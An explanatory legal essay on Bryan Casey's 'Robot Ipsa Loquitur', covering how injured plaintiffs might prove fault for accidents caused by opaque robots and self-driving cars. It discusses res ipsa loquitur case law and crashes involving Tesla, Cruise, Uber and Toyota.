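# Bryan Casey's "Robot Ipsa Loquitur" and proving fault when AI is opaque

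## What must an injured person prove, and when can the accident itself be the evidence?

*Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019), by Bryan Casey, is an American law review article about how a person injured by a robot can prove that somebody was at fault. Casey, then a lecturer at Stanford Law School, uses "robot" to mean any hardware or software that behaves intelligently, though most of his examples are self-driving cars. A robot may run on millions of lines of code, and parts of it may be opaque, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot readily explain how one led to the other. By 2019 many legal scholars thought this would make the ordinary law of negligence unworkable, and several wanted to replace it. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Casey answered that the accident and the robot's own records can serve as evidence of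 fault, so an injured person need not find the error in the software. His title plays on *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a rule that takes its name from an 1863 English case about a barrel of flour.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care (fault, or breach), that this failure caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Each of these must be more likely than not, meaning above 50%. If a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her wrist, the company operating it plainly owes people on the pavement a duty of care, and an X-ray proves the injury, so the dispute will be over fault and causation.

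An accident alone does not normally prove fault, since careful people have accidents too. According to Casey, courts look to the plaintiff to identify a precaution the defendant could have taken and to show that the expected harm it would have prevented outweighs its burden. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of this comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. He weighed the burden of a precaution, B, against the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. A defendant who leaves out a precaution is at fault when B < P × L.

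Suppose a robot maker skipped a $50,000 test that would have removed a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $10,000,000, or $100,000, which is twice the price of the test, so the maker should have run it. The calculation counts only the risk that the precaution would have removed, which may be much less than the whole risk. If the test would only have cut the chance from 1% to 0.6%, it would have saved an expected $40,000, less than its price, and a maker who skipped it behaved reasonably, even if somebody then got hurt.

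The formula is easy to apply once someone supplies the numbers. But a plaintiff who cannot find out why the robot swerved cannot say which test would have caught the error, so she has no numbers to supply, a problem that existed long before computers.

### The barrel of flour

On 18 July 1863, Joseph Byrne was walking along Scotland Road in Liverpool when a barrel fell from the storeroom above Abel Boadle's flour shop and hit him on the shoulder. Bystanders carried him unconscious into the grocer's next door. He was lame for life, and he sued for £700. *The Law of Falling Objects* (Webb, 2007) reconstructs the day's events from law reports and newspapers.

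Byrne had little evidence. According to the report of *Byrne v. Boadle*, one witness did not see the barrel until it struck, and another saw it falling but did not know why. Byrne did not remember being hit, and nobody from the warehouse testified. The trial judge dismissed the claim for lack of any evidence of negligence, and Byrne took it to the Court of Exchequer in London.

There Boadle's barrister argued that no evidence connected the barrel to Boadle's men, since the buyer's own servant might have been lowering it, and that no evidence showed carelessness, since the men might have been using the utmost care. Chief Baron Pollock interrupted, "There are certain cases of which it may be said res ipsa loquitur". Another judge, Bramwell, observed that Byrne had no means of knowing what had happened, while Boadle, who did know, chose not to tell the jury. All four judges found for Byrne.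 Pollock reasoned that a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence and that this one was in Boadle's custody. He said Boadle had to prove any facts inconsistent with negligence.

Webb traces the reasoning to earlier cases in which courts presumed that railways and stagecoach companies were negligent when passengers were hurt. In *Byrne*, the judges extended it to a claim by a stranger in the street against an ordinary shopkeeper, but said it did not apply to every accident.

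American courts later drew a three-part test from Byrne's case. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily does not happen without negligence, something within the defendant's "exclusive control" must have caused it, and the plaintiff must not have contributed to it. Byrne's case meets all three conditions, the last because he was only walking past.

The phrase "exclusive control" has caused trouble ever since. Casey recounts that William Prosser, the leading American torts scholar of the mid-twentieth century, called it "misleading and pernicious". A driver controls a car, but if the axle snaps, the natural suspect is whoever supplied the car. Section 328D of the Second Restatement of Torts (1965), a summary of the law that courts often follow but need not, therefore dropped the phrase. It requires instead that the evidence sufficiently eliminate other responsible causes, including the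 conduct of the plaintiff and of third parties. The evidence need not rule those causes out completely. Lewis & Clark Law School's teaching outline, *Res Ipsa Loquitur*, gives the test as whether the defendant was more likely than not a negligent party responsible for the accident.

The requirements still vary by state. The New York State Unified Court System's *Res Ipsa Loquitor*, a section of its guide to the state's law of evidence, still requires exclusive control. The Illinois Courts accept control at the time of either the injury or the negligence, and no longer require the plaintiff to prove her own due care. This difference matters a good deal for robots, because the company that wrote the software has often handed the machine to someone else before it hurts anyone. Under the Restatement's wording, a plaintiff can still use the doctrine against that company by ruling out misuse and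 bad maintenance.

The other condition, that such accidents ordinarily involve negligence, is harder to meet than it seems. Twerski (2009), in *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, describes the plaintiff as proving negligence from a generalization, which the defendant can defeat only by showing that it should not apply to the facts. The generalization therefore needs to be true, and it can be false even when carelessness makes the accident much more likely. Suppose careful workers drop one barrel in a million and careless workers drop one in ten thousand. If only one lift in a thousand is careless, then in ten million lifts careful workers will drop about ten barrels and careless workers about one. Most falling barrels would then be nobody's fault. Jurors know enough about warehouses to reject those figures, but they have no such experience with a new kind of robot. Experts, whom the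 New York courts allow to "bridge the gap" in a jury's common knowledge, may not have much either.

### The same inference for a defective product

A plaintiff can also sue a manufacturer in products liability, which is nominally strict, meaning she need not prove fault. But she must prove a defect, and for a design defect that usually means identifying a reasonable safer design, which brings back most of the difficulty of proving fault. Section 3 of the Third Restatement of Torts: Products Liability (1998) does not always require proof of a specific defect. A court or jury may infer that a defect existing at the time of sale caused the harm if incidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect and other causes alone do not account for this one.

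Casey uses Section 3 as his statement of res ipsa loquitur and treats the two rules as more or less the same, but not all judges do. In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, in August 2026, Judge Porter pointed out that a manufacturer has usually lost control of its product by the time of the accident. Section 3 also allows two inferences where res ipsa allows one. They are that a defect caused the accident and that the defect was there when the product left the manufacturer. Millentine Coates said that the airbags of her 2002 Ford Explorer had gone off by themselves and sent her into a hillside. The car's restraint control module should have logged the event but had recorded nothing. Her expert proposed taking the module apart, but nobody did. The federal appeals court, predicting how the courts of the Virgin Islands would rule, refused her the inference because the car and the module had survived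 and she was "theoretically capable" of proving a specific defect directly. It added that, after fourteen years, three owners and several repairs, there was too little reason to blame Ford anyway.

That reasoning is a problem for anyone hurt by a robot. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, its software usually survives intact and can in theory be inspected, but it may well be unintelligible. A court might distinguish a neural network from a module that an engineer can take apart, and Porter acknowledged that courts elsewhere have split on whether the product must be lost or destroyed. Section 3 is also not the law everywhere. In *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway* (2004), Justice Hecht wrote that it does not accurately restate Texas law.

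### What the inference does in court

Nearly every American state recognizes res ipsa loquitur, but its effect varies. In most states it creates a permissible inference. The case goes to the jury, which may infer negligence from the accident but does not have to, even if the defendant offers no evidence. In a few states it creates a rebuttable presumption, so a defendant who offers no evidence loses on the issue of negligence. The European Union has written rebuttable presumptions into its product liability legislation. A third version, which Webb reports has largely died out, required the defendant to prove that it was not negligent.

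Even the weakest version gives defendants a reason to explain what happened, because the inference lets a jury find against a defendant who could otherwise have safely stayed silent. Chief Justice Gibson used this pressure about as hard as any American judge has in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra went into a California hospital to have his appendix out and woke with a pain near his right shoulder, which grew into paralysis and wasting of the muscles. Two doctors who examined him later attributed it to physical injury, one of them specifically to pressure or strain. Ybarra had been unconscious, so he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, or with what, and the trial judge threw out his case. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that everyone who had had any control over his body, or over the instruments that might have injured him, could be called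 on to explain their conduct.

Gibson based this on the defendants' practical access to the evidence, which the patient lacked. He limited the holding to unusual injuries that patients suffer while unconscious and under treatment. After a second trial, held without a jury, the judge found against all the defendants, according to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949).

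A robot accident can look similar, with a sensor supplier, a software developer and a fleet operator each blaming the others. But somebody in the operating theatre probably knew, or could have worked out, what had happened to Ybarra's shoulder, whereas the developer of an opaque system may not know why it did what it did. Pressure to disclose will still bring out test results, incident reports and logs that bear on whether the developer took care, but it can't bring out an explanation if nobody has one.

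### Two different gaps

Opacity can leave a plaintiff unable to show that the system's behaviour caused her harm (a causation gap) or that anybody should have prevented that behaviour (a fault gap). Res ipsa loquitur developed in response to the fault gap. Nobody doubted that the barrel had injured Byrne, but he could not say what Boadle's men had done wrong.

Suppose a diagnostic program inexcusably misses a tumour and the patient dies. If the patient would have had only a 40% chance of surviving with a prompt diagnosis, the miss probably did not cause the death, and the claim fails under the ordinary standard. Inferring that the developer was careless would not save the claim, because it would not change the patient's chance of survival.

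Beglinger (2019) gives a real example of the same difficulty. Surgeons finished an operation with conventional laparoscopic equipment instead of the da Vinci surgical robot, and the patient, Roland, was left with daily abdominal pain and erectile dysfunction. He sued the robot's manufacturer on the malfunction theory, as the inference in section 3 is usually called. Even if the robot had certainly malfunctioned, it would still be unclear whether the malfunction injured him or whether the operation would have done so with any instruments.

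The inference does extend to causation when the plaintiff can rule out other explanations. Ybarra largely could, because the injury was to a healthy part of his body, nowhere near his appendix, and he had had no pain there before the anaesthetic. Coates claimed that the airbags had caused the crash, but she could not rule out that the crash had set them off, because the module had logged neither event. A working log might have shown which came first. Casey bases his version of the rule on such records and treats the code itself as inaccessible to the plaintiff, much as Boadle's warehouse was to Byrne.

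## How does Casey's rule find fault without opening the software?

The scholars Casey argues against expected fault to be hard to find in the code. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, whose version of this view he considers the most developed, predicted that disputes over blame would become disputes over "esoteric, algorithm-based design differences", needlessly burdening courts and victims. Others thought that to prove fault, a plaintiff would have to search millions of lines of code for a hard-to-find flaw.

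Casey replies that courts have always dealt with drivers whose inner workings nobody understands. A human brain is at least as opaque as a neural network, and in theory experts could argue about reaction times and attention after every crash. They rarely do, because the law judges how the person drove. Courts use traffic codes, road signs, driving tests and rules of thumb about liability to work out what a reasonable driver does, then compare the defendant's conduct with that. Casey makes the same point about manufacturing, since courts already decide cases about ordinary modern cars, which run on roughly 150 million lines of code. For robots, he suggests similar shortcuts, such as performance metrics, data audits, simulations and road tests.

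This is why Casey compares opaque software to Boadle's warehouse, which Byrne did not have to see inside. Investigators can infer whether a robot's code was faulty from what the robot and everyone around it did. They have more evidence than Byrne had, because a robot must sense its surroundings to move. Its event data recorder, which logs what a vehicle sensed and did, keeps a detailed record from its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

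Casey also presumes that the robot was not at fault if the record shows that a human was careless. Nothing in Byrne's case supports this presumption. Res ipsa loquitur helps a plaintiff prove negligence, and proof that one party was careless does not clear the other.

The warehouse comparison is also weak because Boadle's men, who might have been careless, were inside the warehouse, while nobody is inside the software. Any carelessness probably happened months earlier, in an office where engineers chose what to test and managers chose when to put the car on the road. That office is a better match for the warehouse than the software is, and the car is closer to the barrel.

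### When is the robot the driver?

The rule applies only if the robot, rather than a person, was in control. The usual test is the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of automation, which run from 0 (the human does everything) to 5 (the car can drive anywhere a human could). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the human does the rest. At Level 3, it does all the driving in some conditions, but the human must take over on request. At Level 4, it can handle the situation even if the human ignores the request. Several legal scholars place the break with existing law between Levels 3 and 4.

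Casey thinks the levels of driving automation are confusing because they grade the driving as a whole, when the harm may come from a single task. Automatic emergency braking, for example, doesn't take over the driving, but it brakes without the driver's input. A car can also be driverless without any software, as when a parked car's brake fails and it rolls down a hill.

Casey proposes two questions instead. Was a particular automated function active when the harmful event occurred? If so, did it rule out, or should it have ruled out, any expectation that a human would respond properly to a request to intervene? If both answers are yes, the loop is closed and responsibility for the task moves to the manufacturer. Otherwise, the loop is open and responsibility stays with the human operator. The same car can switch between the two from moment to moment. The loop is open if Tesla's Autopilot,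 which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, misses a truck that the driver could have seen. It is closed if a software error makes the car surge into the truck before anyone can react.

### Brown's Tesla and the Cruise Bolt

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown's Tesla Model S, with Autopilot on, hit the side of a truck that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. Brown died instantly. The truck driver implied that Brown had been doing more than 85 mph, and said Brown had been watching a Harry Potter film. The car's data showed it was going 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, and investigators found no evidence of the film. As Casey recounts, the data also showed that Brown had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes when they should have been there, despite seven warnings. He had seven seconds to react to the truck but did not brake or steer. The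 police cited the truck driver for failing to give way.

Newspapers called this the first driverless death. Casey calls it an open-loop accident, because Tesla had told drivers to stay in control and Brown was still responsible for the car. (He also calls Autopilot a Level 3 system. After a similar fatal crash at Delray Beach, Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, called it "partial automation", which is the name for Level 2. The disagreement rather supports his complaint about levels.)

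A manufacturer may still be at fault when the loop is open. The NTSB attributed the Williston crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". Its chairman also blamed "the lack of sufficient system controls". At Delray Beach, the NTSB listed Tesla's design and the company's failure to restrict the system to suitable conditions as contributing to the crash. Casey accepts that such cases raise new questions about how far a company may rely on human supervision, but he treats these questions as separate from how well a robot drives. In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, Robertson (2024) argues that the carmaker is likely to face primary liability when marketing has encouraged misplaced trust and the driver cannot retake control in time.

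By Casey's own definition, Brown's crash also involved a closed loop, the car's automatic emergency braking. It neither warned Brown nor braked, according to Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007*, the record of an inquiry by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Tesla could answer that the braking was not meant to work reliably against vehicles crossing the car's path. That is an ordinary dispute about design, but it means the result of the two-question test depends on which function a lawyer picks.

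The other crash in the pair happened in San Francisco on 7 December 2017. A Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), abandoned a lane change and collided with a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. Casey treats this as a closed-loop accident, even though a safety driver sat behind the wheel, as California required, and Casey says the system needed that person's constant vigilance. He distinguishes the two crashes on the ground that the Bolt gave no warning and did not request help, so the driver had about as much of a role as a passenger in a train crash.

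That is a poor way to separate them. Brown was warned to keep his hands on the wheel, but nothing warned him about the truck. If a duty to watch the road kept the loop open for Brown, it should have done the same for a Cruise employee whose job was to watch the road.

The time available to intervene separates the two cases better. Brown had seven seconds. *Blame Game* (Baron, 2018) reports that Nilsson's lawyer, Sergei Lemberg, said that according to the police report, Cruise's driver tried to grab the wheel and steer away, but the collision happened simultaneously. If a loop is closed when no human has a fair chance to intervene, as in the example of the surging Tesla, then the Bolt's loop was closed and Brown's was open. This version of the test is workable, but a jury may have to decide how much time was enough, and it can't determine that from the car being in autonomous mode.

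### Four kinds of accident

Casey sorts closed-loop accidents by whether they involved only robots and whether the circumstances give clear evidence of the cause. Drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and property all count as "non-robot."

| Accident | Inference | Who must answer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and non-robot, clear evidence | If the human was careless, the robot was not at fault. If not, a defect or negligence explains the robot's part. | Whichever side the evidence implicates | That side or its insurer |
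| Robot and non-robot, no clear evidence | A defect or negligence, unless evidence shows the victim was solely responsible | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, if it cannot rebut the inference and the jury draws it |
| Robots only, clear evidence | Fault behind the robot that, say, hit a stopped car | That robot's manufacturer | That manufacturer or its insurer |
| Robots only, no clear evidence | None that points to one robot | The companies, between themselves | Fleet insurance pays passengers, and the companies divide the cost |

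Casey expects most accidents to come with clear evidence. When a human is involved, investigators first look for human carelessness. If they find none, they infer that the robot's part in the accident was the kind that ordinarily results from a defect or negligence. That inference is premature, because the plaintiff must still show that such accidents ordinarily involve negligence. This is easy enough when a car veers into the next lane for no reason, but much harder when a car hits a child who ran out from behind a van.

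The rule puts the most pressure on manufacturers when an accident is unexplained. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist at night, with no witnesses and an unclear log. The cyclist shows that the robot hit her and that no human was supposed to be controlling it, and nothing suggests that she alone was to blame. Casey would give her a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to win if the manufacturer offers nothing in reply. The manufacturer then has a strong reason to disclose its records, and Casey calls this use of the rule information-forcing. The manufacturer might produce sensor data showing that she swerved, or service records showing that the robot's owner had skipped repairs. If it has nothing, the jury can make it pay, and Casey thinks it is almost certainly the party best placed to bear the cost.

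The rule's force depends on whether a state only permits an inference of fault or creates a rebuttable presumption of it. Casey mentions this difference in a footnote and suggests that consistency between states may matter more as automated accidents become more common.

Jurors' lack of experience with new robots is a particular problem here. Casey relies on Prosser's remark that the inference may arise when an accident is "more or less a mystery". But in Byrne's case only the details were a mystery, because anyone could see that barrels do not normally fall from warehouses onto passers-by.

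Casey thinks unexplained crashes between robots will be very rare, because fault would have to remain unclear under traffic law, maintenance standards, manufacturing rules and industry practice even with two event data recorders running. He complains that the scholars who fear such crashes never describe one, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose two self-driving cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road each find the middle lane empty, signal, and move into it at the same moment. Perfect logs from both cars would show what happened, but they may not show that either car was more to blame. Insurers would probably split the bill, which is roughly what Casey expects.

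Casey is confident about who pays because he assumes self-driving cars will operate in fleets, like taxis. Uber and Lyft already provide up to $1 million of cover for injured passengers. A passenger in a robot fleet would claim on similar insurance, and the companies could argue about fault afterwards or set up a private system for dividing costs. But Casey concedes that some victims will still be third parties. A pedestrian hurt by two colliding robots, for example, has no such policy to claim on. The Michigan law he cites makes manufacturers insure their fleets for accidents in which the driverless system is at fault, but nobody can establish that fault in these cases.

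### Nilsson v. General Motors

Oak Street, where Nilsson fell, is one-way with three lanes. The Bolt was travelling at 12 mph in the centre lane in heavy traffic when it began to move into a gap on its left. A minivan ahead slowed, the gap closed, and the Bolt returned to the centre lane. Nilsson had been riding at about 17 mph between the centre and right-hand lanes, which California allows, and had moved into the space the Bolt was leaving. GM told regulators that he "glanced the side" of its car. Nilsson said the car suddenly veered back and struck him. The police blamed him for passing on the right when it was not safe.

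Casey's scheme would class Nilsson's accident as one between a robot and a non-robot with clear evidence. Investigators look for human carelessness first, and the police had found some, so the robot was presumably not at fault and Nilsson would lose. But the officer's opinion would not bind a court, and Casey says that the officer took statements from Nilsson and the safety driver but doesn't say whether the officer saw any data. Both sides may also have been careless, in which case California law would let a jury divide the responsibility.

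A few logged facts would probably settle who was at fault. The log should show where the Bolt was when Nilsson entered the centre lane, whether it started back before or after he came alongside, and whether it had detected him. If it had left the lane completely, as he alleged, he was riding into open road, but if it was still across the line, he was squeezing past a car that was still changing lanes. At those speeds he was gaining about seven feet a second, so he would have needed about two seconds to ride from the rear bumper of a small car to the front. If the Bolt had tracked him for two seconds and moved right anyway, or had failed to detect a motorcycle in plain view, a jury could infer that something was wrong with the car without knowing which line of code was responsible. If the Bolt was already back in its lane and he steered into it, his claim would fail.

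The plaintiff alleged that the human driver had "commanded" the lane change, according to *Lemberg Law Sues General Motors for Injuries from a Self-Driving Car* (Lemberg, 2018). This is weak evidence of an open loop because the collision happened while the car was returning to its original lane, and nobody alleged that the driver had ordered the return.

Nilsson sued in January 2018 and settled with GM about four months later, so no court ruled on any of this. According to the filing quoted in Engadget's *GM settles with motorcyclist over accident with self-driving Bolt* (2018), they planned to have the case dismissed "with prejudice", which would stop Nilsson from suing again. GM admitted no fault. Casey suggests that a straightforward finding of fault probably encouraged the quick settlement. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor whom Baron interviewed, had predicted that companies would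 settle quickly when their technology seemed to be at fault and fight hard when they blamed the other driver. By that reasoning, GM's decision to settle even though the police report favoured it suggests that it saw a problem with the car. GM may equally have decided that a trial would cost more than the claim was worth.

### Naming a defendant

Casey concedes that the rule does not identify whom to sue. A plaintiff must still show who was negligent, even when it is obvious that somebody was. He thinks that in a closed-loop case it will usually be the manufacturer, unless somebody else modified the robot or maintained it badly.

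Statutes complicate this because many assume that a driver is human. In 2015 Google asked NHTSA to treat its self-driving system as the driver, since many federal standards required equipment to be near "the driver" or the driver's seat. NHTSA saw the logic but replied that new rules take a long time, and recommended that Google apply for an exemption. Several states have since changed their definitions, and Michigan treats an engaged automated driving system as the driver for purposes of traffic law. The wording matters in court because showing that a driver broke a traffic law is one of the easiest ways to prove fault. The provision that the police applied to Nilsson governs "the driver of a vehicle", so a plaintiff who wanted to use a similar rule against the Bolt would first have to establish who the driver was under the law.

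### The car's driving or the company's care?

Nilsson accused the Bolt of driving negligently, but a car cannot owe him a duty of care. Casey says in a footnote that Cruise was still the responsible party. The accusation therefore has to be restated as a claim about the company, and there are two quite different ways to do that.

A court could treat the car's driving as the company's own, much as it holds an employer responsible for an employee's careless driving. Nilsson would then only have to prove that the Bolt drove worse than a reasonable driver would have. GM's testing would be no defence, just as an employer cannot escape liability by showing that it trained its van driver well. The comparison with human brains fits this approach, because human drivers are accused of driving badly and courts therefore judge them by their conduct.

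Alternatively, the court could look for carelessness by the people who designed, tested and released the car. The bad lane change would then be only a piece of evidence. Nilsson would have to persuade a jury that cars do not ordinarily do this unless the developer has neglected a reasonable precaution, and GM could answer with its test records. If GM had simulated a million abandoned lane changes beside motorcycles and never seen the error, the jury could decide that the car drove badly but GM took reasonable care, and Nilsson would get nothing. Hand's formula, which Casey defends, fits this approach because the company is the one that can take precautions.

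Suing over a defect would not clearly avoid the choice. The products liability inference concerns a defect that existed "at the time of sale or distribution", which fits awkwardly with a car that Cruise was operating itself. A design defect claim would also usually raise the question of what was reasonable again.

Casey writes of inferring "negligence or a design defect" but doesn't settle whether the negligence lies in the car's driving or in the company's own conduct. If the company is liable for negligent driving by the car, the crash records may be all that a plaintiff needs, but a careful company will sometimes pay for an error it could not reasonably have prevented, which is close to the strict liability Casey opposes. If the company is liable only for its own carelessness, the plaintiff may also need the company's test files, which no event data recorder contains. Nilsson alleged that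 GM had the duty and that the way the car "drove" breached it, and the case settled before a judge had to decide what that meant.

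## Do the machine's records settle who was at fault?

Casey bases his confidence in crash records mainly on evidence from California, which since 2014 has required companies testing automated vehicles to report any collision that causes injury or property damage. He counts at least 120 reported crashes between January 2014 and September 2018, 86 of them with the car in autonomous mode. He attributes two of the 86 to the automated system and almost all the rest to people. He writes that none led to a significant dispute over fault, and he found no report of one going to trial. He concludes that the authorities settled blame and compensation every time without seeing the software.

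### The California crashes

The lack of trials means little, because 86 crashes between ordinary cars would probably not have led to a trial either, especially if they included as many minor bumps. For comparison, Casey cites the roughly 30,000 crashes that people contested in California's courts in 2015, but he doesn't say how many crashes the state had in total. He puts the national total at more than six million a year, and California has about 12% of the country's population, so as a rough estimate the state might have 720,000 crashes a year, of which about 4% end up in court. At that rate, 86 crashes would produce three or four lawsuits. The actual 86 produced at least one, Nilsson's, which settled, as most lawsuits do.

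It is also unclear who decided fault. Manufacturers wrote the reports, and they have an obvious interest in how their own crashes are described. Casey relies on these reports and on a survey of the 2018 crashes by the news site Axios. He also cites a TechCrunch article about event data recorders to show that investigators worked from the cars' logs, but the article dates from May 2016, before Nilsson's accident and all the crashes in the Axios survey. The police may have examined the data in some of these cases, but Casey doesn't show that they did.

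Many of the crashes were probably easy to judge. Casey gives two examples, both from 2019 and so outside the period he counted. In one, a driver ran into the back of an automated car waiting at a traffic light. In the other, the car was edging forward at a stop sign. Insurers have blamed the driver behind for generations, without needing sensor data. That habit could hide a fault in the automated car, which may have been hit because it braked for no good reason. Its log would record the braking, but someone would have to ask to see it.

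These were also test cars, each with an employee behind the wheel to prevent the worst mistakes. Any error the employee caught in time is missing from the crash reports. If the employee took over just before the impact, the crash may be among the 34 that Casey leaves out because the car was not in autonomous mode.

Casey concedes that nobody formally applied res ipsa loquitur in any of these cases, and calls them informal versions of it. The data do support the modest claim that when a person drives into a robot, others can usually assign blame without examining the software. The harder cases are those where the robot made the mistake and nobody can say why. Casey counts at most two of them in California.

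### What the Toyota plaintiffs had to prove

Casey cites lawsuits over Toyotas that allegedly accelerated by themselves, though his account conflates two cases. He says that the plaintiffs never found the exact error in the code, but that jurors in the federal multidistrict litigation, which gathered similar lawsuits before one judge, applied res ipsa and found for the plaintiffs.

The federal case concerned a Camry driver named St. John. Toyota asked for summary judgment, meaning a ruling without a trial, because she could not identify a precise software defect or trace its effect on the throttle. Toyota argued that the only reasonable inference was that she had pressed the wrong pedal. The judge disagreed in 2013, holding that a reasonable jury could find from her testimony and other evidence, "much of it expert evidence", that the car had kept accelerating while she braked. This ruling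 supports Casey's point that a plaintiff need not find the exact error, but it decided only that a jury could hear the case, not that Toyota was at fault.

The jury verdict came in *Bookout v. Toyota*, in an Oklahoma state court. In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in her 2005 Camry when she lost control of the throttle, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota. The foot brake did not stop the car, so she used the parking brake, which left skid marks of 150 feet and 25 feet. The car crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard". Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could add punitive damages.

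Before the trial, a Toyota spokeswoman told Claims Journal (2013) that the company's electronics could not cause unintended acceleration in any real-world scenario. The plaintiffs disputed this with an analysis of the software. Michael Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for his expert testimony, describes about 18 months of work on Toyota's source code in a secure room in Maryland, with a team that included three other engineers from his firm.

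Barr explained how the car could accelerate out of control. Its engine software consisted of 24 programs, called tasks, that were all meant to run continuously. One of them, known at trial as Task X, handled the accelerator pedal and ran the main failsafes. A single corrupted bit of memory could stop it. Another task would then keep powering the throttle, without the failsafes that should have detected the problem. When engineers stopped Task X in a test car with its cruise control set to 68 mph, the car accelerated past 90 mph and no failsafe acted for 30 seconds.

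A second expert, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the overall design. In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), he testified that Toyota's two chips could not check each other properly because they shared a component. He called the design defective because one fault could defeat both chips.

Barr admitted that he could not identify the specific defects with complete certainty. He concluded that the death of Task X was more likely than not, partly by eliminating other causes. Photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, inspectors found no mechanical problem, and the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. His reasoning is very close to res ipsa. Graham Esdale, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, partly credited the skid marks for the verdict, telling Safety Research & Strategies that Toyota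 "just couldn't explain those away".

The case supports only half of Casey's argument. The plaintiffs won without finding the exact error, but they had read the code. The skid marks showed that Bookout was braking, and Barr's work showed that the car could accelerate anyway, which Toyota denied. NASA engineers had already looked for such a fault for the government and failed to find one. In a statement on the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr says his team found what NASA had been looking for. A jury might have believed Bookout without Barr's testimony, but because he did testify, the case can't show that his work was unnecessary.

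It was also the kind of expensive work Abraham and Rabin feared. Eighteen months of a team's time is hard to justify for a $3 million claim, but the cost could be spread across the hundreds of similar lawsuits Toyota faced, and Barr had already written a report for one of them, St. John's. A pedestrian whose wrist was broken by a delivery robot could not spread the cost this way. If the robot ran on a neural network, reading the code might not explain the error however much was spent, though engineers could still provoke the failure in a test robot and watch what happened.

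### When records mislead or go missing

The Toyota evidence also gives a reason to distrust a machine's records. Barr said that restarting the car erased the traces of a software failure, and that a corrupted throttle command looked the same as the driver pressing the pedal. A recorder that relied on that software could have made an innocent driver appear at fault. A self-driving car's log has the same problem if it stores only the objects the software identified. Raw camera and lidar data are better evidence because they don't depend on the software's interpretation.

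Raw footage can still mislead people. On the night of 18 March 2018 (Casey says February), an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the dashcam video, she seems to appear suddenly out of the dark. Tempe's police chief said that she "came from the shadows" and that no human could have reacted in time. But the car also had lidar and radar, which work in the dark. Casey argues that people should judge a robot by what it can sense, not by what a human driver could have seen.

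The NTSB found from the fuller data that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. This finding is a success for Casey's method, although it required a federal agency with access to Uber's data and engineers.

Casey writes that investigators eventually blamed Uber "squarely", but the NTSB's final finding was that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. This fits poorly with Casey's presumption that the robot is not at fault when a human was careless, because the people who designed the system and supervised the driver were careless too.

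On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran into her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had clear video of all this, but regulators did not learn what it showed. Cruise employees tried to play it to them over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later found the employees had meant to let the video "speak for itself". California suspended the company's driverless permits in October 2023. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

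The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* had trouble getting the car's crash data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The car sent its crash data to Tesla within minutes, but Tesla later told the plaintiffs it could not find them. The plaintiffs' forensic expert then recovered a copy from the car's computer. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

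In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs did not need res ipsa because their claims concerned defective design and inadequate warnings. By Casey's test, the loop was open and responsibility for the driving stayed with McGee, but the jury still held Tesla partly responsible.

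Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition of business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. Florida, Alabama and Georgia did the same, and asked the court to cut the punitive damages if it upheld the rest, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

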